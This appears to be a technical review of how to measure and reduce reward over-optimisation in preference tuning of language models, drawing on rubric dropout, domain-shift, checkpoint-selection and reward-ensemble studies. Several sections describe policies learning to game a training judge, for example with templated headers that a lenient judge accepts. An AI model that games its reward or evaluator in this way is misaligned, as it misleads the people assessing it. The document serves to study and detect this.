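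Using the same seeds for two methods can make comparing them more precise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics with GRPO and with a new method, using the same three seeds for each. Across seeds, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GRPO and 0.6 for the new method, but the new method's lead was much steadier, at 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Three pairs are few, but they suggest that a seed often raised or lowered both methods' scores together.

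Sometimes an error bar based on the test prompts misses most of the uncertainty in a win rate. Zhang and Ranganath trained models to maximise win rate directly, using different strengths of KL penalty. With one version of the objective on Anthropic's dialogues, the win rates were 69%, 42%, 49% and 69% as $\beta$ rose from 0.001 to 1. The quoted errors were at most 1.5 points, so the choice of test prompts cannot explain these swings. Zhang and Ranganath attribute them to difficult optimisation and suggest using several seeds.

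Two seeds may produce very different models even when their training rewards are similar. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to early pretraining snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter model, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. For a snapshot taken after 4 billion tokens, two seeds had nearly identical training rewards, but only one model improved substantially on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems. The other barely improved with one attempt per problem, and with 32 attempts it did worse than before GRPO.

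The two runs' rewards on held-out problems began to diverge about midway through training. This instability was absent for snapshots taken after 10 billion tokens. Bansal and colleagues disclose that their main plots show the favourable seed for the early snapshots, which creates the same kind of bias as reporting the best checkpoint. Their experiment concerns mathematics and barely pretrained models, not preference tuning, so it does not show how often preference-tuned models diverge in this way.

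### What smoothing and weight averaging do to the evidence

A moving average makes a trend easier to see, but it can also create the appearance of one. With a window of five checkpoints, neighbouring points on the smoothed curve share four of their five scores, so pure noise turns into slow waves that look like a rise and a decline. Smoothing also flattens a real peak, and if the window includes only past checkpoints, it delays the apparent start of a decline. A team should plot the raw scores too and base its statistical tests on them.

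Averaging is more useful for comparing two runs or two separate stretches of one run. In one of Wang's examples, two coding models trained from the same starting checkpoint differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired test. After Wang averaged the results on each question over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors. The increase came from reducing the noise in the answers, and the averaged comparison applies to a stretch of training rather than to any single checkpoint.

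Heineman and colleagues found that averaging late checkpoints' scores also improved decisions about pretraining data. Across 30 tasks taken together, small-model comparisons correctly predicted the order of larger models 71.3% of the time with averaging, up from 68.9% without it.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints creates a new model, which has to write its own answers. Its win rate need not equal the average of the original checkpoints' win rates. The averaged model may be less affected by the last few updates, so a steady win-rate curve for averaged models does not show that the underlying policy is steady. To check whether the policy declined, a team should compare original checkpoints with each other, or averaged models with averaged models.

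### A rule for calling a decline real

No single test covers every source of movement. A reasonable rule, which a team should settle before looking at the results, is to call a decline real only if it passes four checks:

1. On fresh prompts, a line fitted to at least five checkpoints, from the apparent peak onwards, slopes downwards by more than two standard errors.
2. A paired test on those prompts finds that the last checkpoint is worse than the apparent peak.
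3. A second training seed also declines over a similar range of KL divergence.
4. A second evaluator, unrelated to the first, finds a decline in the same saved answers.

The line uses all of the checkpoints, so one lucky or unlucky score matters less. To take account of shared prompts, fit a separate line to each prompt's results. If $s_{it}$ is the result on prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar t$ is the average of the checkpoint numbers, the slope for that prompt is

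$$b_i = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,s_{it}}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

The average of the $b_i$ is the slope of the win-rate curve, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose five checkpoints have win rates of 64%, 62.5%, 63%, 60.5% and 60% on 805 fresh prompts. The fitted line falls by 1.0 percentage point per checkpoint. If the results of any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the slope is about 0.38 points, so the decline is 2.6 standard errors. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints gives a decline of 2.3 standard errors.

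This standard error does not cover real fluctuations in the policy, which raise or lower the results on many prompts at once. These fluctuations appear as scatter around the line, but five points are too few to measure that scatter well, so the rule also requires a second seed. If the second run stays level, the decline may have been specific to the first run, and a third seed would be more informative than more prompts.

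The judge's errors may also have changed as the policy changed. If the two evaluators disagree, it is therefore better to have human raters compare a sample of the answers than to add more prompts.

If these checks don't confirm a decline, the run may still have declined. With the same level of agreement between checkpoints as in the paired example, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a 4.8-point decline with 805 prompts. For the same chance of detection, the decline would have to be 9.6 points with 200 prompts and 12 points with 129. A team with only 129 prompts should therefore report the confidence interval for the change, since the test could easily miss a 5-point loss.

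## When in-domain and out-of-domain results diverge

A decline that passes those checks is real for the prompts and evaluators the team used, but the same run can score quite differently on other prompts. Papers often compare a rising score on the training domain with a falling score on a new domain, but the two scores often come from different evaluators as well as different prompts. The fall therefore may not mean that training has made the model too narrow, as these papers often conclude.

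### Separating the prompts from the evaluator

Two kinds of prompt and two kinds of evaluator make four scores:

| | Training evaluator | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar prompts** | Proxy score, familiar prompts | Gold score, familiar prompts |
| **New prompts** | Proxy score, new prompts | Gold score, new prompts |

Familiar prompts are fresh ones from the same source as the training prompts, so memorised answers cannot raise the score. The direction in which each score moves late in a run helps to diagnose the problem:

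| Diagnosis | Proxy, familiar | Gold, familiar | Proxy, new | Gold, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor transfer | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| Gaming of the evaluator | Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Evaluator misled only on new prompts | Rises | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Ambiguous | Rises | Not measured | Not measured | Falls |

If an improvement transfers poorly, the two evaluators agree, but scores rise only on familiar prompts. If the policy has learned to exploit the training evaluator, the evaluators disagree even on familiar prompts. A run can have both problems, and all four scores can rise despite a fault that both evaluators miss.

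An invented example shows how much depends on the missing scores. Suppose a paper reports that the proxy score on familiar prompts rose by 12 points while the gold score on new prompts fell by 6. The 18-point difference has two parts, and their sizes depend on what happened to the gold score on familiar prompts:

| Change in gold score, familiar prompts | Part due to the evaluator | Part due to the prompts |
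|---|---|---|
| +10 | 2 points | 16 points |
| −4 | 16 points | 2 points |

If the gold score rose by 10, the team probably needs more varied training prompts. If it fell by 4, the team needs a better reward, and more varied prompts would not help much. The directions of these changes are more reliable than their sizes because the evaluators' units may differ.

The repeated DPO rounds of Kim and colleagues are a real case that remains ambiguous. Scores from the reward model that had picked the training answers rose each round on both familiar and new prompts. Either better answers or answers tailored to that reward model would produce this rise. IFEval accuracy fell over the same rounds, but that could reflect either gaming or the loss of a skill that training did not exercise.

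### Two judges on new prompts

Yang and colleagues measured three of the four scores. Their reward came from rubrics instead of preference pairs. Each prompt has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share met. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on either medical or science prompts, sampling 16 answers to each prompt.

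GPT-4o mini judged the answers in training. Every 20 steps, it also scored answers to prompts outside the training set, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the same answers as the gold judge. The medical models answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, which has physician-written rubrics. The science models answered 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The 8-billion-parameter models trained without any remedy scored as follows:

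| Score | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge, training prompts, average over steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Training judge, new prompts, average over steps 400–600 | 68.5% | 87.6% |
| Gold judge, new prompts, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Gold judge, new prompts, peak | 31.2% | 67.5% |

On both sets of new prompts, the gold score fell late in the run while the training judge's score kept rising. On the medical prompts, it fell only about 3 points from the best of 30 evaluations, so part of that fall is probably luck. On the science prompts, it peaked near step 200 and then fell 21.5 points to about 46%, a drop far too large to be explained by luck.

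On the new prompts, the two judges scored the same answers against the same rubrics, so a change of prompts cannot explain why one score rose while the other fell. The policy had most likely learned to game the training judge, although the gold judge's own errors may also have changed. At step 600 on the science prompts, the training judge accepted 89.5% of the criteria and the gold judge only 46.0%. The training judge rejected only 0.1% of criteria that the gold judge accepted, so almost all of the disagreement was over criteria that only the training judge accepted.

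Yang and colleagues write that the damage is largest out of distribution, but they cannot compare it with the damage on familiar prompts because they have no gold judge scores for those. They could have had the gold judge score answers to a few hundred held-out prompts from the training source, at the peak and at step 600.

The drop from 98.0% to 68.5% under the same judge does not establish poor transfer either, because HealthBench-Hard has different rubrics, which may be harder to satisfy.

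The science training set derives from ResearchQA, so the 368 science test prompts are also closer to held-out prompts with new rubrics than to a new domain. Yet the science model declined much more than the medical one. If distance from the training prompts were the main cause, the medical model would probably have declined more, though the two tests differ in too many ways to settle this. Part of the science decline may come from truncation, because every late answer reached the length limit.

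### What rubric dropout changes

Rubrics are easy to exploit when the same general criteria, such as clear language or good organisation, recur across many prompts. A policy may satisfy "well-organised" on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. To counter this, Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria in a given step, so their rewards remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

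On average, dropping a share $f$ of the criteria multiplies an answer's lead over its group by $1-f$. GRPO's normalisation removes that change of scale, so what remains is mainly added noise. If $c_k$ is what criterion $k$ contributes to the lead, and each criterion drops out independently, the variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

Suppose an answer is 4 points ahead of its group and $f$ is 0.5. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the lead is 4 on half of the steps and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 2. If four criteria contribute 1 point each, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 1. Broad improvements therefore get a steadier training signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

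Dropout hardly changed the peak gold scores on new prompts, but it reduced the later decline. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter models, where "late" is the average over steps 400–600:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

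The reward on training prompts stayed between 94.8% and 98.0% in all six runs, so it did not reflect these differences. Dropout did not prevent the decline, since both science runs with dropout still lost 16 to 18 points from their peaks. Yang and colleagues extended the runs with no dropout and those with 50% dropout to two epochs, and the dropout runs stayed ahead.

The medical benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout runs, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout. Its late gold score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Their main results use the higher figure and report a gain of 3.0 points, but the other run shows no gain. The medical gains of 1 or 2 points at 8 billion parameters could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The science gains of 6 to 7 points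 are harder to explain that way. For every model size and domain, at least one dropout setting beat the run without dropout, which also suggests that dropout helps.

A variant called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. For example, one rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow has four criteria about the anatomical reasons. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all four disappear in only one of every 16 steps on average. Dropping them as a block with the same probability removes all four in half the steps.

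Block dropout improved the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six combinations of size and domain. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the later pair of runs in the repeated medical set-up. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

### Training on one domain and testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, supply the kind of score missing from the rubric study, an independent evaluation on the training domain. They started from pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). They tuned them with DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO and ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning and a preference loss in one stage. Each experiment had a source domain for the preference data and a target domain for testing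 transfer:

| Task | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | News articles |
| Advice | Questions to engineers | Questions about cooking |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm |

For summaries and advice, GPT-5 nano compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset. For safety, the score was the share of answers that a moderation model did not flag as unsafe. Neither evaluator supplied the training signal, so the study reports gold scores on familiar and new prompts but no proxy scores.

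To validate the judge, three people rated 60 answer pairs from each advice domain. They agreed with the judge on 62–80% of pairs, and the average agreement between people was 69% for engineering and 77% for cooking. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. The judge was not checked this way on the summaries, which produced the largest differences between domains.

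Karouzos and colleagues measure transfer by the generalisation gap, which is the source win rate minus the target win rate. For Llama's summaries, with supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning both on source data, the results were:

| Training | Source win rate | Target win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
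| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

They conclude that offline methods such as DPO over-specialise and that GRPO prevents this. The gap supports that conclusion, but the target win rates do not. DPO, GRPO and PPO finished within 2 points of one another on news articles, the target domain, so their gaps differ almost entirely because of their results on Reddit posts, the source domain. DPO's gap is large because it did so well on Reddit posts, and PPO's is negative partly because it made the model 15 points worse on them.

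The gap between source and target win rates can widen even when results on the target domain improve. DPO widened Llama's gap from 23.5 to 31.8 points, but it also raised the model's win rate on news articles by 22 points, although the preference data contained no news articles. When win rates are converted to Bradley-Terry rewards, the gain is about 1.8 on the source domain and 0.9 on the target, so roughly half of the improvement carried over.

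The untuned model already had a gap of 29 points, which preference tuning cannot have caused. The reference summaries for news articles may be harder to beat than those for Reddit posts. A team should therefore report the change in each domain since the start of preference tuning, and treat the gap as a secondary figure.

These results cannot show whether or when performance declined during training, because Karouzos and colleagues evaluated only the final checkpoints, after one epoch for summaries and advice and four for safety. DPO's 58.1% on news articles could have followed a steady rise or a fall from an earlier peak.

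The advice experiments show how the evaluator can hide poor transfer. The gaps between in-domain and out-of-domain results were small, but models tuned on engineering questions tended to answer cooking questions in an engineering style. One answer explained the vegetables under a roast turkey mostly as a way to manage hot fat. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers that suited the wrong community, the win rate of the Llama model tuned with DPO on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The instruction was bound to lower some scores, but the win rate of a model tuned on answers to cooking questions rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

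That second model was tuned on the target domain with pseudo-labels instead of human preferences. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, wrote new answers to the target prompts, and the model was trained to prefer these to the dataset's own answers. For summaries, this raised DPO's win rate on the target domain, news articles, from 58.1% to 78.5%. The same procedure on Reddit posts reached only 62.9% on news articles, so most of the gain came from training on the target domain rather than from the larger model's better writing.

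### Why results separate late in a run

Narrow training prompts are the simplest cause. The reward covers only those prompts, so training has no reason to preserve what other prompts need. This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose general criteria such as good organisation carry 60% of the weight in the training rubrics but only 20% in the rubrics for a new domain:

| Checkpoint | General criteria met | Specific criteria met | Training-domain score | New-domain score |
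|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 70% | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Later | 100% | 65% | 86% | 72% |

The later checkpoint is better by the training domain's standards but worse by the new domain's. Both evaluators would show this, so it is a case of poor transfer.

Templates can produce both poor transfer and gaming. Late in the rubric runs without dropout, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. These meet structural criteria on almost any prompt, and a lenient judge may also accept them as content. On the science prompts at step 600, the gold judge accepted 41.9% of criteria requiring a comparison without dropout and 55.9% with 50% dropout. For criteria requiring examples, the share rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. This is consistent with templates replacing analysis, but Yang and colleagues broke down the criteria at only one step, so it is unclear which ones declined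 first.

The policy's answers also change on familiar prompts, which can make the proxy less accurate there too. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested new prompts and new answers separately. It compared how well DPO's implicit reward and a separately trained reward model picked the preferred answer. On data like the training data, the separate model was better in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, it was better in over 90%, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

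The implicit reward also did worse than the separate model when the prompts stayed the same and only the answers came from a different language model. Late in training, a policy's own answers resemble those of a different model, so its implicit reward can be unreliable for them, even on familiar prompts.

The implicit reward's lower accuracy affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on fresh prompts, starting from a model with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. The win rate rose to 13.9% when the separate reward model was used to choose the new pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used. Since it rose in both cases, a less accurate proxy does not always lead to a decline.

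### Loss of diversity

As a policy settles on a few high-scoring patterns, its answers to a prompt become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues measured this by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles. They converted each summary into a vector representing its meaning, then subtracted the average similarity between pairs from one. A value near zero means the model keeps producing nearly the same summary.

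| Llama's training data | Fine-tuning only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Pseudo-labelled news articles | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity. Both online methods, PPO and GRPO, preserved it with pseudo-labels, but PPO produced the least diverse outputs of all the methods when the training data came from Reddit.

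The models with the highest win rates on news articles were among the least diverse. About 10% of the summaries from pseudo-labelled training followed one template, opening with "The article discusses" and then describing what the author argued or advised. The larger model that wrote the training answers used this template at nearly the same rate, but only about 0.2% of human-written summaries did. A win rate cannot detect this repetition because the judge compares each summary only with its reference, and each summary reads well on its own. A team can detect it by sampling several answers to each prompt at every checkpoint and tracking their average similarity and the frequency of the most common openings.

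Lower diversity is a serious loss for someone asking for story ideas but matters little to someone who wants one accurate news summary. In the rubric runs on science prompts, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 over steps 300–600 without dropout and 0.347 with it. The less varied policy also had the lower gold score, but the loss of variety may not have caused the decline, since both could result from the policy settling on a template.

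### Skills outside the training domain

Preference tuning can also weaken skills the model already had. Najafi and Fyshe used ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading to track this over their five epochs of training. By the fifth epoch, average accuracy had usually fallen, by an amount that depended on the method and on $\beta$.

For each DPO model, they report the point with the best average accuracy and the point with the best win rate, across all epochs and values of $\beta$:

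| Model size | At best accuracy: accuracy | At best accuracy: win rate | At best win rate: accuracy | At best win rate: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 36.6% | 57.1% | 35.0% | 71.8% |
| 1 billion | 47.7% | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.2% | 64.0% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The checkpoint with the highest win rate is never the one with the highest accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, choosing by win rate gains half a point of win rate but loses 1.8 points of accuracy, which is not worthwhile if the model also has to answer factual questions. For the 360-million-parameter model, it gains nearly 15 points of win rate and loses 1.6 points of accuracy. Selecting the best of several scores exaggerates such differences somewhat. The two checkpoints may also come from runs with different values of $\beta$, so the table does not show a decline within a single run.

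Win rate can rise with little loss of accuracy. With Najafi and Fyshe's method, the 135-million-parameter model's win rate, averaged over the values of $\beta$, rose steadily from 47.7% after one epoch to 67.3% after five. At its highest win rate, the model's accuracy was only 0.4 points below its peak. Najafi and Fyshe say their method preserves general skills better than DPO, but this depends on model size. At 8 billion parameters, DPO had the higher peak accuracy and win rate.

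An average over ten tests can hide a large loss on one of them. If accuracy falls by 10 points on a mathematics test and rises by 1 point on each of the other nine, the average falls by only 0.1. The individual test scores matter most for skills that users rely on but that the preference data rarely covers.

Preference tuning can also make a model worse in the domain it trains on. In their safety experiments, Karouzos and colleagues first fine-tuned OLMo on pseudo-labelled answers to requests about violence. Its answers then passed the moderation check 99.8% of the time on cybercrime requests and 95.6% on requests about violence. Adding DPO on pseudo-labelled pairs from the same domain lowered these figures to 74.5% and 63.1%, whereas KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%. A test on cybercrime requests alone would have revealed the loss, but evaluators could have mistaken it for poor transfer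 because they would not have seen that the model had also become less safe on requests about violence.

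## Choosing a checkpoint and testing a remedy

When scores disagree, as win rate and accuracy did for Najafi and Fyshe's DPO models, a team still has to release one checkpoint. The usual selection rules need different data and go wrong in different ways:

| Rule | What it needs | When it picks badly |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Nothing | Quality peaked earlier |
| Lowest validation loss | Held-out preference pairs | A lower loss comes with worse answers |
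| Highest reward score | The training reward model | The policy has learned to exploit that model |
| Highest win rate | A judge, an opponent and fresh prompts | The judge is misled, the prompts are narrow, or the checkpoint was lucky |
| KL limit | A limit taken from an earlier run | The peak has moved since that run |

### What each rule risks

The last checkpoint is a reasonable choice for a short, tightly constrained run. Many learning-rate schedules end near zero, so late updates are small and the final weights fluctuate less than earlier ones. But if a run has passed its peak, the last checkpoint includes all of the degradation since then. In the story-writing run, the last checkpoint's gold rating was about 300 points below the best checkpoint's.

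Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest validation loss, which is standard practice elsewhere in machine learning, worked badly for DPO. On their training curves, the point with the lowest loss on held-out UltraFeedback pairs did not coincide with the point with the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates. They conclude that stopping on this loss cannot prevent over-optimisation.

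One possible reason is that the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a policy ranks 80 of 100 held-out pairs correctly with a margin of 1, and the other 20 wrongly with a margin of −1. Its average loss is 0.51. If further training triples every margin, the policy still ranks the same 80 pairs correctly, but the loss rises to 0.65. A team that stops at the lowest loss would reject the later checkpoint even if its answers had improved.

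The loss and the win rate came from different prompts and different judges, which may explain some of the disagreement. Measuring win rate on UltraFeedback's own held-out prompts would show how much. For now, the result is good evidence against relying on validation loss alone, and it agrees with what Rafailov and colleagues found within a single epoch.

Recent papers still select checkpoints and settings by proxy scores. *Rubric-Grounded RL* supports choosing by held-out reward from the training judge, which can favour whichever checkpoint exploits that judge most. Choosing by preference accuracy can favour settings that make the policy's own answers worse, as did the $\beta$ that Najafi and Fyshe chose for their 1-billion-parameter model.

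Selecting a checkpoint by win rate at least tests the answers users will see. However, the highest win rate is partly luck, and any bias in the judge affects which checkpoint is chosen. Barla and colleagues compare methods by each one's best win rate against the initial model, which favours methods with more checkpoints and settings to choose from.

A KL limit needs no judge during the run, but someone has to find the limit first. Wang and colleagues showed with PPO and GRPO runs that a limit tuned for one algorithm can be wrong for another, and the theory relating the limit to data size does not yet give a usable number. A limit works best as a safeguard for repeated runs of nearly the same recipe.

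### A worked example

In this invented run, a team trains a policy with reinforcement learning, saves six checkpoints, and compares each with the starting model on 805 in-domain and 805 out-of-domain prompts.

| Step | Training reward | KL (nats) | In-domain win rate | Out-of-domain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 1 | 58% | 55% |
| 200 | 0.74 | 4 | 64% | 60% |
| 300 | 0.83 | 9 | 67% | 61% |
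| 400 | 0.89 | 16 | 68% | 58% |
| 500 | 0.93 | 25 | 68% | 54% |
| 600 | 0.96 | 36 | 67% | 51% |

A sensible rule is to keep the earliest checkpoint whose win rate is within one standard error of the best on both the in-domain and out-of-domain tests. The best in-domain win rate is 68%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the checkpoints above 66.4% qualify, which are steps 300 to 600. The best out-of-domain win rate is 61%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the threshold is 59.3%, and only steps 200 and 300 are above it. Step 300 is the only checkpoint that qualifies on both tests, so the team keeps it.

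Preferring the earliest checkpoint makes sense because small differences in win rate may be noise, while the extra drift is certain.

| Rule | Step chosen | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 600 | 67% | 51% |
| Highest training reward | 600 | 67% | 51% |
| Highest in-domain win rate | 400 or 500 | 68% | 58% or 54% |
| KL limit of 5 nats | 200 | 64% | 60% |
| KL limit of 20 nats | 400 | 68% | 58% |
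| Within one standard error on both tests | 300 | 67% | 61% |

The table omits validation loss because this run has a reward model and no DPO loss. Out of domain, step 600 hardly beats the starting model, and it wins 80 fewer prompts than step 300. Someone who looked only at the training reward and the in-domain win rate would see little wrong with it.

The team then tests steps 200, 300 and 400 on fresh prompts from both domains. Suppose step 300 now scores 66% and 59%. The team should report these figures, because luck had probably raised the original 61%. Step 300's out-of-domain lead over step 400 was only about 1.8 standard errors, so the fresh prompts could reverse it. To avoid switching back and forth, the team should decide beforehand to keep step 300 unless step 200 or 400 beats it by more than two standard errors in a paired test.

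This rule stops too early when the tests are small. With 129 prompts instead of 805, the standard errors are over 4 points, so step 200 passes both tests and the rule picks it. The rule can also fail to find any checkpoint when performance in the two domains peaks at very different steps. In that case, the team has to weight the tests by how often users ask each kind of question.

The step-300 checkpoint was also saved while the learning rate was still high. If the schedule was meant to end at step 600, a new run that lowers the learning rate to zero by step 300 may give a better model with the same amount of drift. That model would need its own evaluation.

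### How to test a remedy

Papers often introduce a remedy for over-optimisation with a plot in which quality declines under the usual method but not under the new one. Such a plot has at least three possible explanations. The remedy may produce better answers than the usual method did at its best, it may reach the same peak quality and then stay there, or it may train more slowly, so that the plot ends before the decline begins.

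The four 200-step runs below use Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to illustrate the difference. The standard run uses the earlier values, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, and the other three represent invented remedies.

| Run | Peak gold score | Gold score at step 200 | KL at step 200 | Gold score at 80 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.8 | 1.1 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Slower training | 1.8 | 1.8 | 20 | 1.1 |
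| No fall after the peak | 1.8 | 1.8 | 80 | 1.8 |
| Better reward model ($b = 0.35$) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 80 | 2.1 |

At step 200, slower training and the remedy that prevents the fall have the same gold score. Their scores differ at 80 nats of drift, because by then the slower run has declined as much as the standard run. Stopping the standard run at its peak would give the same model as slower training, in half the steps.

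A good test therefore plots the same independent score against both training steps and KL divergence, and reports its peak and final values. A team that can find the peak reliably should care most about whether the remedy raises it, but a team without a trustworthy evaluator may gain more from a remedy that reduces the decline afterwards, since it is likely to stop training too late. Rubric dropout, for example, barely changed the peak but improved late checkpoints.

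Both methods should also be tuned over the same number of settings, and KL divergence must be measured from the same original model. Equal KL is an imperfect basis for comparison because best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning use KL at very different rates. It works best for comparing two versions of one algorithm.

### Reward-model ensembles

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tried three ways of combining their scores. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case optimisation, takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, takes the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance between the models' scores.

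In this invented example, one of the five models greatly overrates answer B:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The mean still favours B, while the two conservative scores favour A.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' experimental design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and much smaller reward models. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, the gold score did not decline with either conservative method. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging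 the reward models' scores did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy.

These best-of-$n$ comparisons are at equal KL because KL is calculated from $n$ alone. The percentages describe the final score, so they reflect both a better policy and the single models' decline. Sampling stopped at 8.4 nats, while PPO runs reach much higher KL.

With PPO, the conservative methods alone reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. In the noisy-label runs, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid the decline, which lowered its gold score considerably. Coste and colleagues chose each method's penalty by its final gold score, and a team without a gold model would have to guess. Many of their PPO comparisons use the score after a fixed 3,000 steps, but the same number of steps does not always produce the same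 amount of optimisation. The policy improved more slowly with the largest reward models, so they doubled the number of steps for those.

Later results are more mixed. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trained a policy so that its implicit rewards matched those of a reward model or an ensemble of them. On a helpfulness dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble version won 49.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 46.9%. The version with a single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. An ensemble of successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no gain, probably because the checkpoints make similar mistakes.

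The main limit of the approach is that the reward models can share mistakes. If all five learned from the same data that longer answers are better, all five will overrate a long, empty answer, and taking the lowest score will not help. A team also has to train several reward models and run all of them on every answer, but the extra compute is moderate because these models can be small compared with the policy.

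### Retraining the reward model between rounds

An ensemble still has to extrapolate once the policy writes answers unlike those in the training data. Iterated RLHF addresses this directly by collecting preferences on the policy's new answers after a round of training, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. They ran most set-ups with eight seeds.

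In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL, provided each round restarted from the original fine-tuned model. The whole curve of gold score against KL rose from round to round, so the remedy passes the equal-KL test and did more than slow training. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

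More data explains part of the improvement. The best results came from training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds, which by round four gave it four times as many labels as in round one. But Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on only the latest round's data, and these still did much better than the first round's model, which was trained on the same number of instructions. This suggests that labels on the policy's current answers are more useful than labels on old ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because this set-up had only four seeds.

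Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, the run over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement but could not recover the worst seeds. A team that continues from its last policy therefore has to choose the checkpoint for the next round carefully, because starting from one past its peak can ruin every later round.

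Wolf and colleagues also tested whether combining the reward models from different rounds could replace retraining on all the data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging and worst-case scoring both improved substantially, and by round four they came close to the results of retraining on all the data. The smaller reward models may have been too inaccurate for combining them to help.

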